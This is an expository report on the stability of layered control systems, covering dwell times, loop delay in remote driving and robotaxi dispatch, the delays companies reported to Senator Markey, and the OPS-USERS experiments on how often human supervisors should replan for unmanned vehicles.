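Vermillion, Menezes and Kolmanovsky (2013), in *Stable Hierarchical Model Predictive Control Using an Inner Loop Reference Model*, design control loops for systems such as flight controls, where they found no clear separation in speed. Earlier designs required the inner loop to settle completely within each step of the outer loop. In theirs, the designer chooses a model of how the inner loop should respond, the outer loop plans with that model, and the inner loop is designed to match it. If the match is imperfect, stability depends on a small gain condition. An error in the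 inner loop changes the outer loop's commands, which cause a new error in the inner loop. The errors die out as long as the new error is smaller than the original one. They also limit how much the plan may change from one step to the next.

Robot arms have a similar problem because the manufacturer usually builds the inner loop and does not let the customer change it. Customers program an outer loop and assume that the inner loop is fast enough, which is roughly true only for slow tasks. Wang, Ren and colleagues call this an "ad hoc assumption" in *Dynamic Modularity Approach to Adaptive Inner/Outer Loop Control of Robotic Systems* (2016). They designed an outer loop that adds a correction for the arm's dynamics to each speed command and learns the unknown quantities as it runs. They proved that this design is stable without the assumption, and tested it in simulation and on a commercial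 arm.

Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems*, use a simpler form of coordination. They calculate how far the vehicle can stray from the planned path, then keep the path at least that far from every wall. They simulated a robot moving through a maze with corridors at least 0.75 units wide and a planner that ran once a second. When the tracking controller ran twice a second, the robot could stray by at most 0.23 units, which left room for a path down the middle. When the controller also ran once a second, the limit rose to 0.83 units, which left no safe path. A ratio of only 2 was enough in this simulation, though it compares update rates, not time constants. The method also assumes that the vehicle's dynamics are linear and that there are no disturbances such as wind, and it guarantees that the robot is clear of the walls only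 when the planner updates.

Other designs develop the two layers together or merge them. *Coordinating Planning and Tracking in Layered Control Policies via Actor-Critic Learning* (2024) trains a planner and a tracking controller at the same time, with an extra neural network to coordinate them. *A Unified Finite-Time Sliding Mode Quaternion-based Tracking Control for Quadrotor UAVs* (2025) removes the separation between position and attitude control. One drawback of the usual arrangement, according to the paper, is that the inner loop needs a much higher gain than the outer loop to keep the system stable.

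All of these outer loops are software, so they can use an accurate model of the inner loop at every step, which a human supervisor can do only roughly. Tightening the limits is the easiest of these ideas to adapt, because software can do it for the supervisor. If a robotaxi can stray up to 30 cm from a path, the supervisor's software can reject any path that passes within 30 cm of a parked car.

### Switching between stable controllers

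Many vehicles have several modes, each with its own controller. Even if every mode is stable when tested separately, switching between them at the wrong moments can make the vehicle unstable.

Suppose a drone can hold its position in a firm mode or a gentle mode. Its distance x from the target follows one of these equations:

Firm: d²x/dt² = −4x − 0.2 · dx/dt
Gentle: d²x/dt² = −x − 0.2 · dx/dt

Both modes are stable but have little damping. Each swing is about 15% smaller than the previous swing to the opposite side in firm mode, and about 27% smaller in gentle mode.

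If the drone is released one metre from the target in firm mode, the strong pull brings it to the target after 0.8 seconds at 1.84 m/s. If the mode switches to gentle at that moment, the weaker pull takes longer to stop the drone, which travels 1.59 metres past the target. The mode then switches back to firm and the cycle repeats. The drone accelerates under the strong pull and brakes under the weak one, so each swing is 59% larger than the last. After five swings, which take about 11 seconds, it is 10 metres from the target.

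A minimum dwell time prevents this. It is a rule that the vehicle must stay in a mode for a certain time before it may switch again, so that the error shrinks by more during the wait than it can grow at the switch. If a switch can multiply the error by at most μ, and the error then shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), any dwell time longer than

ln(μ) / λ

is enough. For the drone, changing from firm to gentle can roughly double the swing. Each mode shrinks the swing at a rate λ of 0.1 per second, so the formula gives about 7 seconds. The drone can manage with half of that in each mode, because changing from gentle to firm never enlarges the swing. A vehicle with more damping needs less time. The occasional quick switch is also harmless if the vehicle then stays in one mode long enough to make up for it.

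A supervisor might cause this trouble by switching back and forth between two driving modes while watching the car respond, but only with unlucky timing. With the drone, someone would have to switch about every second, in step with the swing. A more likely cause is software that changes mode whenever a measurement crosses a threshold, because the measurement can cross it again as soon as the mode changes. The dwell time should therefore apply to all mode changes, whether a person or software requests them. The usual exception is an order to stop, which cannot wait. Engineers then have to check that the vehicle can safely enter the stopping mode from any other mode at any moment, and that the vehicle stays in that mode until it has settled.

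Changing a goal is different from changing a controller. If a supervisor keeps sending a robotaxi to one depot and then the other, the car may drive back and forth all day, but its speed and steering will remain under control. In a stable linear loop, set points that stay within limits produce motion that stays within limits, however often they change. The motion can swing more and more widely if the supervisor chooses each new goal in response to what the vehicle has just done, because that closes an outer loop around the vehicle. A minimum time between goals helps in both cases. Control Global's *Cascade control recommendation tips* (2014) similarly recommends for industrial plants that the outer controller must not change the set point faster than a slow inner loop can respond.

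### What the ratio means for a human supervisor

The loops easily pass the test when the inner loop is the vehicle's speed control and the supervisor acts every few minutes. If the car has a time constant of 3 seconds and the supervisor changes its speed limit every 5 minutes, the interval between changes is 100 times the time constant. This kind of instability is therefore mainly a danger when the supervisor intervenes directly in a fast loop or changes a plan before the vehicle has finished carrying out the previous one.

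Remote driving is the clearest case of a person acting directly in a fast loop. If the person corrects the steering about once a second and the car takes half a second to respond, the ratio of these times is only about 2. People can still drive because they look ahead and learn how the car responds, much as the outer loop does in the design by Vermillion and colleagues. Delay on the radio link makes this harder.

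Changes of plan are easier to overlook, because the supervisor seems to be acting slowly. A robotaxi that is still looking for somewhere to turn round has not settled, even if its speed control settled long ago. Technocrazed's *Cascade control* compares the outer loop to a manager whose delegation fails if their goals are shorter-term than the tasks they hand out. The designer should therefore compare the supervisor's interval with the slowest process that the instruction starts, which for a new route is usually the drive itself.

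Fleets can respond even more slowly. A supervisor might send 10 taxis to a district that is short of 10, see that only 4 have arrived after 5 minutes, and send 6 more. The district would then end up with 6 too many. A display of the taxis already on their way would prevent the mistake without making anyone wait.

Waiting long enough does not help if the correction is too large. If the supervisor always waits for every taxi to arrive but sends 25 when the district is short of 10, the district will have 15 too many. If the supervisor then overreacts in the same proportion and withdraws about 37, the district will be short of about 22. Whenever a correction is more than twice the error, the next error is larger than the last, no matter how far apart the loops are in speed. A designer has to check the size of the supervisor's corrections as well as their timing.

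The taxi example treats the supervisor as a linear controller, whose response is proportional to the error. This is a reasonable approximation for someone who continuously steers towards a target, and aerospace engineers have long modelled pilots this way, with a gain and a delay. It is rougher for someone who occasionally adjusts a single number, such as a speed limit or the number of taxis in a district. An engineer can still use it in the second case by testing a wide range of gains, including implausibly high ones, to see whether any causes trouble.

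The model is not credible when the supervisor chooses between different kinds of action. A person who sees a blocked road may wait, reroute the car, send it past the obstacle or call the police, and none of these responses grows in proportion to the blockage. They may also ignore ten small problems and react strongly to the eleventh, change their mind about the goal, or miss the problem because they were looking at another car. No single gain or time constant describes this behaviour, so a ratio calculated from one would be meaningless.

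Skogestad notes that people often make the decisions in the upper layers of a plant by hand, and he limits his paper to automated ones. In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) propose a general theory of control in three layers. The fastest layer keeps the vehicle on its path, the middle one plans the path, and the slowest decides the mission. They describe the vehicle's motion with continuous equations, but for the slowest layer they use formal logic and a finite set of states and actions. That description suits a supervisor's choices better than a damping ratio does, although the theory still assumes a decision-maker that always follows its rules.

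An engineer can test which description fits by giving supervisors the same simulated problem at different sizes. If their corrections grow roughly in proportion to the error and vary little between trials, the linear calculation is worth doing. If the supervisors instead switch abruptly from one kind of action to another, the engineer can still use the ratio to check the automated loops and a dwell time to limit mode changes, but will need trials with real supervisors to learn how the whole system behaves.

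## Allowing for delay in the human loop

A person who corrects a vehicle always acts on information that is slightly out of date. The camera image takes time to arrive, the person takes time to decide, and the error may have changed before the correction has any effect. The total time from an event to the effect of the response, called the loop delay, limits how strongly a person can correct an error without making it worse.

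### How delay turns correction into oscillation

Suppose a remote driver is steering a car back to the middle of its lane, and let x be the car's distance from the middle. If the driver corrects in proportion to the error and there is no delay, then

dx/dt = −k · x

where k is the gain. The error shrinks with a time constant of 1/k and the car never crosses the middle, however high the gain. Now suppose the correction depends on where the car was T seconds ago (T here is the delay, not a time constant):

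dx/dt = −k · x(t − T)

When the car reaches the middle of the lane, the driver is still responding to an earlier picture that shows it off to one side. The car therefore keeps moving across the lane until the driver sees that it has reached the middle. If k is 1/T, a sudden error of one metre leads to an error of half a metre on the other side, and each later swing is about half the size of the one before.

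With a higher gain, the swings last longer. They continue at a constant size when the delay T is exactly a quarter of a cycle, because the correction then always pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. A full cycle then takes 4T seconds, which requires a gain of k = 2π/(4T), so the limit is kT = π/2, or about 1.57. Above this limit, each swing is larger than the last.

To find out when the car returns without crossing the middle, try a solution in which the error shrinks smoothly, in proportion to e^(−st). Putting this into the equation gives

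k = s · e^(−sT)

The right-hand side is largest when s is 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). If k is higher than that, there is no smooth solution and the error oscillates. So the loop is free of oscillation only if kT is at most 1/e, or about 0.37.

Without delay, the loop's time constant would be 1/k, so these limits also show how quickly a person can try to remove an error.

| | Remote driver | Supervisor |
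|---|---|---|
| Loop delay | 0.5 s | 20 s |
| Shortest time constant without oscillation | 1.4 s | 54 s |
| Time constant at which swings never die out | 0.32 s | 13 s |
| Length of one full swing at that limit | 2 s | 80 s |

Both columns assume that the vehicle responds instantly once the delay is over. A car that responds slowly needs an even lower gain, which a designer can estimate roughly by adding the car's lag to the delay. The equation also assumes continuous correction, which is reasonable for a person at a steering wheel, but a supervisor who acts only occasionally requires a different calculation.

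### A dispatcher with an old count

Suppose a dispatcher manages robotaxis in a district that suddenly has 20 too many. Every cycle, say 10 minutes, the dispatcher moves out the full surplus shown on the screen, but that count is always one cycle old.

In the second cycle, the screen shows the 20 surplus taxis from the first, so the dispatcher moves out 20 and the surplus is gone. In the third cycle, the screen shows the count from the second, which is still 20. The dispatcher moves out another 20, and the district is now 20 short. The table shows what happens next, with negative numbers for a shortage.

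| Share of the old count moved | Cycle 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 20 | 20 | 0 | −20 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Half | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −2.5 |
| A quarter | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 2.2 |

A dispatcher who moves the full surplus never settles the district, even though each order is exactly right for the number on the screen. Moving half overshoots by 5 taxis before settling. A quarter is the largest share that never overshoots. (A real dispatcher would have to round to whole taxis.)

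In the earlier taxi example, where the count is up to date, the errors grow only if the dispatcher moves more than twice the surplus. If the count is one cycle old, they grow if the dispatcher moves more than the full surplus. If it is two cycles old, they grow if the dispatcher moves more than about 62% of the surplus, and the dispatcher can move at most about 15% without overshooting.

### Where the delay comes from

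Loop delay has six parts, and stability depends on their sum. The table gives an illustrative breakdown of the remote driver's half-second delay.

| Stage | What happens | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera captures an image and a computer compresses it | 50 ms |
| Transmission | The image travels to the control room | 100 ms |
| Display | Another computer unpacks the image and shows it | 50 ms |
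| Human decision | The driver sees the error and begins to turn the wheel | 200 ms |
| Return | The command travels back to the vehicle | 50 ms |
| Execution | The vehicle's actuators turn the wheels | 50 ms |

Real systems are often slower than this. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, measured 413 ms between a steering input and its effect on the screen in their simulator, with no added network delay and excluding the driver's reaction time. They also cite tests of remote-driving software in which the mobile network added only 36 ms to a total of 150 to 200 ms. Better video processing may therefore shorten the loop more than a better network would.

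Delay on mobile networks is also unpredictable. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite an average delay of 82 ms in one set of American city drives and delays of up to 358 ms in another American study. A designer who uses the average will choose a gain that is too high when the connection is slow.

Execution can take longer than transmission. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports that, for one road vehicle, the network and the steering system together took up to 750 ms to carry out a command. A 2006 experiment with unmanned ground vehicles, also cited by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, found that delay had the same effect whether it occurred on the way to the vehicle or on the way back. The equation predicts this, because it contains only the total delay.

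A supervisor who gives advice spends nearly all of the 20 seconds deciding. A network delay of 150 ms in each direction adds only 1.5%, but waiting for a free operator could add far more.

### The delays that robotaxi companies report

In February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote to seven American companies that develop driverless vehicles, asking how they use remote operators. Among other things, it asked how long a human takes to begin helping after a vehicle requests help, and how long the vehicle then takes to carry out the instruction. Most of the companies that gave a figure reported only how long the data takes to travel in one direction.

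The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table converts each reported time into the distance a vehicle covers at an ordinary city speed and at 10 mph.

| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 15 m/s | Distance at 10 mph (4.5 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, typical | 100–140 ms | 1.5–2.1 m | 0.4–0.6 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 7.5 m | 2.2 m |
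| Waymo, operators in the US, median | 150 ms | 2.3 m | 0.7 m |
| Waymo, operators abroad, median | 250 ms | 3.8 m | 1.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 3.0 m | 0.9 m |
| Motional, vehicle to operator | 300 ms | 4.5 m | 1.3 m |
| Motional, operator to vehicle | 80 ms | 1.2 m | 0.4 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 5.0 m | 1.5 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure given | – | – |

The figures come from the companies themselves and are not strictly comparable, because some are medians, some are worst cases, and the companies may have measured different stages.

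Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, told the senator that its vehicles do not depend on a quick reply. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a lorry should remain safe, for example by pulling off the motorway, even if nobody answers its request.

### Why the same delay matters more to a remote driver

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistance agents answer questions from the vehicle, which can use or reject their advice. In a letter to a senator, Waymo put the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", including the agent's thinking time.

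Waymo and the senator's office disagree about whether operators should work overseas. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, since its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. The senator's office replies that the delay to Waymo's operators in the Philippines is two-thirds higher. Both points are correct, but the difference is only a tenth of a second in each direction. Because the whole exchange takes several seconds, the extra delay is a weak argument against overseas operators. There may be better arguments, such as security.

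Advice from a remote assistant may no longer be right when the vehicle acts on it, so the vehicle has to check it against what its sensors currently detect. Waymo describes a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. But such checks can fail. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The senator's office asks whether the agent had seen outdated images but presents no evidence of this, and a current image can also mislead an agent.

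Tesla also offers remote assistance but allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's reply, an operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets the operator move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

If the link takes 250 ms in each direction, the total delay for an adviser who needs 20 seconds rises to 20.5 seconds. For a remote driver who reacts in 0.2 seconds, it rises to 0.7 seconds, and the shortest smooth time constant rises from about 0.5 to 1.9 seconds. At 10 mph, the car covers about 3 metres in 0.7 seconds, which is manageable on an empty street but not in a tight gap between parked cars. Unfortunately, Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that told the senator it lets people drive its cars remotely, gave no figure for delay.

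Waymo has a tool that falls between the two arrangements. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the way. At that speed, a car moves about 22 cm in a quarter of a second. Waymo told the senator that it had never used the tool outside training.

### Experiments on remote driving

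The senator's letter to Waymo warns that a delay "as small as 300 milliseconds can reduce driving performance", citing a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues in Germany. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) describes the experiment in more detail. Twenty-eight people drove a simulated car with no added delay, or with 150 or 300 ms added in each direction. The simulator added another 67 ms.

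On a pylon course that demanded a lot of steering, the median driver's average speed fell from 20.1 km/h with no added delay to 17.9 km/h with the shorter delay and 14.9 km/h with the longer one. Drivers also turned the wheel further as the delay grew, and they left the lane significantly more often with the longer delay. On a winding road that needed gentler steering, only the longer delay clearly made driving worse. Delay had no significant effect on parking at about 4 km/h. Drivers rated their workload nearly three times as high with the longer delay as with no added delay.

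The 300 ms in the letter appears to be a round trip of 150 ms in each direction. Neumeier concludes that a round trip below 300 ms is good enough for trained operators. The companies gave Markey one-way figures, so they can't be compared directly with 300 ms. If the return is equally fast, Waymo's 150 ms from American centres amounts to a 300 ms round trip, and its 250 ms from abroad amounts to 500 ms. The delays are therefore worse than they look for remote driving, although Waymo's agents do not drive the cars remotely.

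Other descriptions of the same research add to the confusion. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues say the experiment found no significant harm at 150 ms and clear harm at 300 ms, which matches the one-way delays. Neumeier's 2019 slides, *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, list 300 ms as "tolerable" on the basis of a user study. The senator's office later wrote that research suggests 300 ms "can make remote driving dangerous". That claim goes beyond the experiment, which reported results for lane keeping, steering, speed and workload but not crashes.

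Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested more delays in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*. Twenty people drove a simulated car through a double lane change five times at each of seven delays between 0 and 900 ms. Lim and colleagues conclude that performance begins to decline between 300 and 400 ms, but their statistics support a slightly higher threshold. The average deviation from the path was about 19% larger at 400 ms than with no delay, but this difference could easily be due to chance. At 500 ms the deviation was about 60% larger, which was statistically significant, and at 900 ms it was nearly four times as large.

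Drivers slowed down as the delay grew to 300 ms, taking 6.6 seconds to complete the course instead of 5.4. At 500 ms they sped up again and took 5.7. Lim and colleagues think that people gave up on careful driving once they could no longer control the car and just tried to reach the end. Real operators may behave differently, because nobody gets hurt by driving too fast in a simulator. If they do the same, a designer cannot rely on them to slow down when the connection gets worse.

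Trautmannsheimer and colleagues added 100 or 300 ms of delay to their simulator's existing 413 ms and also varied the video quality. Their 25 drivers reversed the steering more often with the longer delay, which fits the idea that delay causes overcorrection. The crash rate was also 2.3 times as high with the longer delay, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6. Because even the best condition had a delay of 413 ms, the experiment can show only what happens when a fairly slow connection gets slower.

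*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) finds that an automated lane-keeping controller, like a remote human driver, performs worse when it steers from delayed camera images. Replacing the remote driver with a remote computer removes the human reaction time but leaves the rest of the delay.

These experiments do not agree on a single safe delay, and the equation suggests there isn't one. Stability depends on the delay multiplied by the gain, and a lane change at speed needs a much higher gain than parking. A delay limit for remote driving is therefore meaningful only for a given speed and task.

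### Pilot-induced oscillation

Pilots have long had the same problem. A pilot pulls back to raise the nose, sees no response and pulls harder. The aircraft then responds to both commands, and the pilot pushes the nose down, also too late and too hard. Engineers call this pilot-induced oscillation. Despite the name, the pilot and the aircraft produce the swings together, and the aircraft may be stable when nobody touches the controls. Easing off the controls often stops the swings because it lowers the gain.

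The problem often appears during landing, when a pilot must quickly correct small errors that could be ignored higher up. On 26 October 1977, Fred Haise was landing Enterprise, the test version of the Space Shuttle, when it began to pitch and roll and bounced on the runway. The motion settled after he eased off the controls. NASA later developed a filter that reduced the effect of the control stick when a pilot moved it rapidly back and forth.

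A possible case of pilot-induced oscillation in a remotely flown aircraft occurred on 1 December 1984, when NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration deliberately crashed a Boeing 720 airliner to test a fuel additive meant to prevent fires. Fitzhugh Fulton flew the empty aircraft from a cockpit on the ground and was supposed to bring it down level on the centre line. Late in the approach, it was slightly to the right. It rolled from side to side as he tried to correct this, and hit the ground with its left wing low. Accounts of the crash compare the motion to a Dutch roll, a combined rolling and yawing that swept-wing aircraft can develop without pilot input, so the case is not a clear example. It is also uncertain how much the delay in the radio link contributed.

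The US Air Force long avoided the risk with its Predator drones by using two crews. One near the runway handled take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and a distant one took over by satellite once the drone was in the air. A satellite link can add a second or more of delay to the loop. With a total delay of 1.2 seconds, the loop can correct errors smoothly only if its time constant is at least about 3.3 seconds, which is too slow for the last moments of a landing.

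### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to lower the gain. A designer can make the remote steering wheel less sensitive, limit how fast the wheels turn, or cap the number of taxis a dispatcher can move in one cycle. But real errors then take longer to correct. A remote driver with a low gain will steer smoothly but may be too slow to deal with a gust of wind or a burst tyre.

Driving more slowly lowers the gain without changing the controls. Suppose a driver points the car towards the middle of the lane by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) for every metre of error. The car then moves sideways at 0.1 times its speed for each metre of error, so the gain is proportional to speed. At 15 m/s, the gain is 1.5 per second. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the gain times the delay, kT, is 0.75 and the car weaves before it settles. At 5 m/s, kT is 0.25 and the car returns smoothly. At about 31 m/s, or 113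 km/h, the same steering would make the car swing from side to side indefinitely.

A lower speed also makes up for the extra distance a car travels before it starts braking. If a car brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 22.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s. An extra half-second of delay adds 7.5 metres, but driving at 12.7 m/s instead brings the total back to 22.5 metres. Neumeier proposes software that recommends a lower speed as the network delay rises, and that accounts for braking distance, curves and the vehicle ahead. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* concludes that its slow-steering vehicle is safe only below 20 km/h. But slowing down isn't always safe, since a very slow car on a motorway is itself a hazard.

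A predictive display compensates for the delay more directly. The software records the commands the driver has sent since the last image left the vehicle, so it can calculate roughly where the vehicle is now and draw it there. The driver can then correct the present error instead of the old one. Similarly, the dispatcher can use a count that leaves out the taxis already ordered to go, and the surplus would then run 20, 20, 0, 0.

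The prediction depends on a model of how the car moves, and on a wet road the car may not be where the model predicts. The software also cannot account for a pedestrian who has stepped out since the last image. It can estimate where visible road users are going, but a car crossing at 15 m/s moves 7.5 metres in half a second, so the error can be large. Lim and colleagues consider current methods of compensating for delay not yet reliable enough to ensure complete safety.

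Tests of such systems also have to prevent drivers from masking the effects of delay by driving very slowly. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) describes a trial in which nine people each drove 11 tasks three times, and the researchers rejected any run with an average speed below 18 km/h. The drivers first practised with a large delay, so the results apply better to trained operators than to beginners.

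The last remedy is to let the person choose a path instead of turning the wheel. The vehicle then follows the path using its own sensors, so the network delay is no longer part of the steering loop. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) tested a version of this in which operators of a miniature vehicle set the path and the speed separately. They preferred it to ordinary steering but took longer. The method works only if the vehicle can still follow a path and stop for obstacles. If its sensors or steering have failed, someone may have to drive it remotely at very low speed or retrieve it.

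## Choosing how often the supervisor steps in

If a supervisor acts too rarely, the vehicles keep following an old plan. Acting too often leaves the supervisor little attention for anything else and may repeatedly disrupt plans that were working. The best interval is somewhere in between, and a simple model shows what it depends on.

### A model of the trade-off

Take the dispatcher who moves robotaxis between districts. Suppose each review puts every taxi in the right place, and the plan then gets worse at a steady rate, with a more taxis in the wrong place every minute. If the reviews are T minutes apart, the number of misplaced taxis climbs from zero to aT and averages aT/2. Suppose also that each review costs c taxi-minutes of service, because some taxis have to turn round. Spread over the interval, this is like having c/T taxis out of service all the time. The total loss is

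L = aT/2 + c/T

which is smallest when

T = √(2c/a)

If one more taxi ends up in the wrong place every 10 minutes, a is 0.1. If each review delays ten taxis by two minutes, c is 20. The best interval is then 20 minutes.

| Minutes between reviews | Misplaced taxis, on average | Taxis lost to the reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
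| 80 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |

An interval half or twice the best one raises the loss by only a quarter, so a designer can work with rough estimates. An interval that is wrong by a factor of four more than doubles the loss. The best review frequency grows with the square root of the rate of change, so a district that changes four times as fast needs reviews only twice as often.

The model leaves out the demand on the supervisor's attention. A review that takes 3 minutes uses 15% of the supervisor's time if it happens every 20 minutes, but 60% if it happens every 5. The model also assumes people review plans when they are supposed to, but experiments show many don't.

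### The OPS-USERS test bed

Most of the evidence comes from one simulator, OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance, where UxVs are unmanned vehicles of any type). Researchers at MIT developed it with the company Aurora Flight Sciences. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes the design. In the simulator, one person supervises four vehicles: a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, a boat and an armed drone. The vehicles search an area for moving targets, track the ones they find and destroy the hostile ones.

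The vehicles divide the work among themselves by auction. Each vehicle picks the tasks that would add most to its own plan and bids what each is worth to it. The vehicles then compare bids, the highest bidder keeps the task, and they repeat this until no two vehicles claim the same task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this takes less than a second, and the vehicles run the whole planning loop once a second.

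The operator decides which tasks are on the list. A separate planner at the ground station proposes a new list, called the strategic plan, and the vehicles receive it only after the operator approves it. The vehicles can then swap tasks or change their paths without the operator's approval, and they keep working if they lose contact with the ground. The operator also classifies targets, adds searches in neglected areas, answers text messages and authorises every weapon launch.

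In the original design, a button turns green and flashes when the planner finds a plan that it predicts will perform 10% better than the current one. Pressing the button opens a screen that compares the two plans. The operator can accept the new plan, try adding tasks to it, or keep the old one.

The time between the supervisor's reviews has little effect on how quickly a vehicle avoids an obstacle, but it does affect how long a new task waits. If a vehicle finds a target just after a review, the vehicles may not receive the task of following it until the next review.

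### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

The ground planner can usually offer a better plan about every 10 seconds. In an experiment, the researchers held these plans back and used the green button and a sound to alert operators every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Thirty-one people each completed three 10-minute sessions, one at each interval, in varying order. They could also open the comparison screen at any time.

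Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, report that rapid replanning could raise operators' workload and worsen overall performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and chose to replan rapidly increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

Only nine of the 31 participants consistently reviewed plans when the system asked them to, and these nine performed significantly better than the rest. They changed about 30% of the planner's plans, so they were not simply agreeing with it. Their utilisation, the share of time they spent on tasks other than monitoring, averaged 44%. Earlier research had found that performance can drop sharply when utilisation exceeds 70%. Among the nine, utilisation did not differ significantly between the three intervals, but with so few people the study could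 easily have missed a moderate difference.

The researchers identified this group afterwards, from how its members had behaved, so the result doesn't show that following the schedule made them better operators. The nine played more video games than average and had no military experience. They may have been better at this kind of task to begin with, or more comfortable with the software.

The nine searched less of the area and found fewer targets with prompts every 30 seconds than with prompts every 120, while 45 seconds was about as good as 120. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The main statistical test, which also included sessions by an operator who accepted every plan, found no significant effect of the interval on either measure. (The up to 50% gain in targets found that the paper credits to human guidance comes from comparing the same nine people with that operator.)

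Some of the improvement in searching at longer intervals may also have come from delays to other work. In this experiment, the vehicles searched between other tasks. Cummings and colleagues suggest that with a longer interval, tracking and attack tasks reached the vehicles later, which left more time for searching.

Many operators had a reason to interfere. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) reports that about 35% of the participants found the planner frustrating, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". Asking such a planner for a new plan more often will not help much, because each new plan is based on the same wrong goals. Clare therefore tested a version in which 30 people could change the planner's goals. They rated their own performance and confidence highest when they could select several goals at once.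 But overall performance and workload did not differ significantly from those with the fixed planner, so the change may have made the operators happier without making the vehicles more effective.

### Letting operators choose the interval

If people ignore a fixed schedule, one answer is to let them set their own. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) added a dial to OPS-USERS that operators could set anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds, or turn off. Twenty-nine people each completed three 15-minute sessions, with the dial starting at 30 seconds in one, 45 in another and 120 in the third. Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions, or 62%.

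| Starting interval | Operators who never changed it | Average setting, median | Average setting, mean | Final setting, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 12 of 29 | 30 s | 65 s | 30 s |
| 45 s | 13 of 29 | 45 s | 70 s | 45 s |
| 120 s | 8 of 29 | 93 s | 102 s | 69 s |

The average setting is weighted by how long each operator kept each interval, and it excludes the ten sessions in which someone turned the prompts off. On average, operators lengthened the two short intervals and shortened the long one, but they ended up closer to their starting intervals than one would expect if the starting value didn't matter. Clare and colleagues call this a framing effect. Some of it may be inertia, because more than 40% of operators left the dial alone when it started at 30 or 45 seconds.

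The dial controlled only the prompts, and operators could still review a plan at any time. Neither the average time between actual reviews nor utilisation differed significantly across the three starting values. Operators who started at 120 seconds varied more, with some reviewing plans rapidly and others seldom. Those who started at 30 seconds more consistently reviewed them rapidly.

Even so, the starting value was associated with differences in performance. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time in sessions that started at 30 seconds. They destroyed the most hostile targets in sessions that started at 45 seconds. The area searched did not differ significantly. Having the dial did not improve performance overall.

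If operators reviewed plans about equally often and were equally busy, something else must have made the 30-second sessions worse. Perhaps the early prompts interrupted them at bad moments, or got them into habits that an average doesn't capture. The sessions also used different scenarios, and although the researchers judged them similar in difficulty, a mismatch could have contributed. Clare and colleagues found no significant correlation between the average setting and any measure of performance, so the experiment does not show that 45 seconds is the best interval, even for this simulator.

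*Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, an August 2010 conference paper by Maere, Clare and Cummings, describes what seems to be an earlier analysis of the same experiment. It reports that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. The increase in targets destroyed makes sense, since an attack task that needs approval starts sooner if the next review comes sooner. Tracking may have suffered because new plans pulled vehicles away from targets they were following, but the paper's summary does not establish this.

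If the trade-off is real, no single interval is best for every goal of a mission. A commander who mainly wants to destroy targets should review plans more often than one who mainly wants to observe targets. A taxi company that cares most about short waits will accept more frequent plan changes than one that cares most about saving electricity.

The 2010 paper also reports that operators favoured particular intervals whatever interval they started with, which seems to contradict a framing effect. The later paper partly resolves this by separating prompts from reviews. The starting value influenced the prompt interval operators chose, but it did not significantly change how often, on average, they looked at a new plan.

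### How far the experiments apply

These experiments are useful for comparing designs. Each person tried every interval, so differences between people should largely cancel out, and the computer recorded everything they did. The experiments also showed that two-thirds of the operators did not reliably follow the schedule, a problem that a calculation would miss.

The specific intervals, in seconds, probably do not apply to other systems. A 10-minute session has room for only five prompts at the longest interval, and it is too short to show how operators behave in the sixth hour of a shift. In the first experiment the vehicles could not be destroyed, and the planner did not account for breakdowns. Operators who made bad decisions lost some simulated targets, but a bad decision in a real operation might kill somebody.

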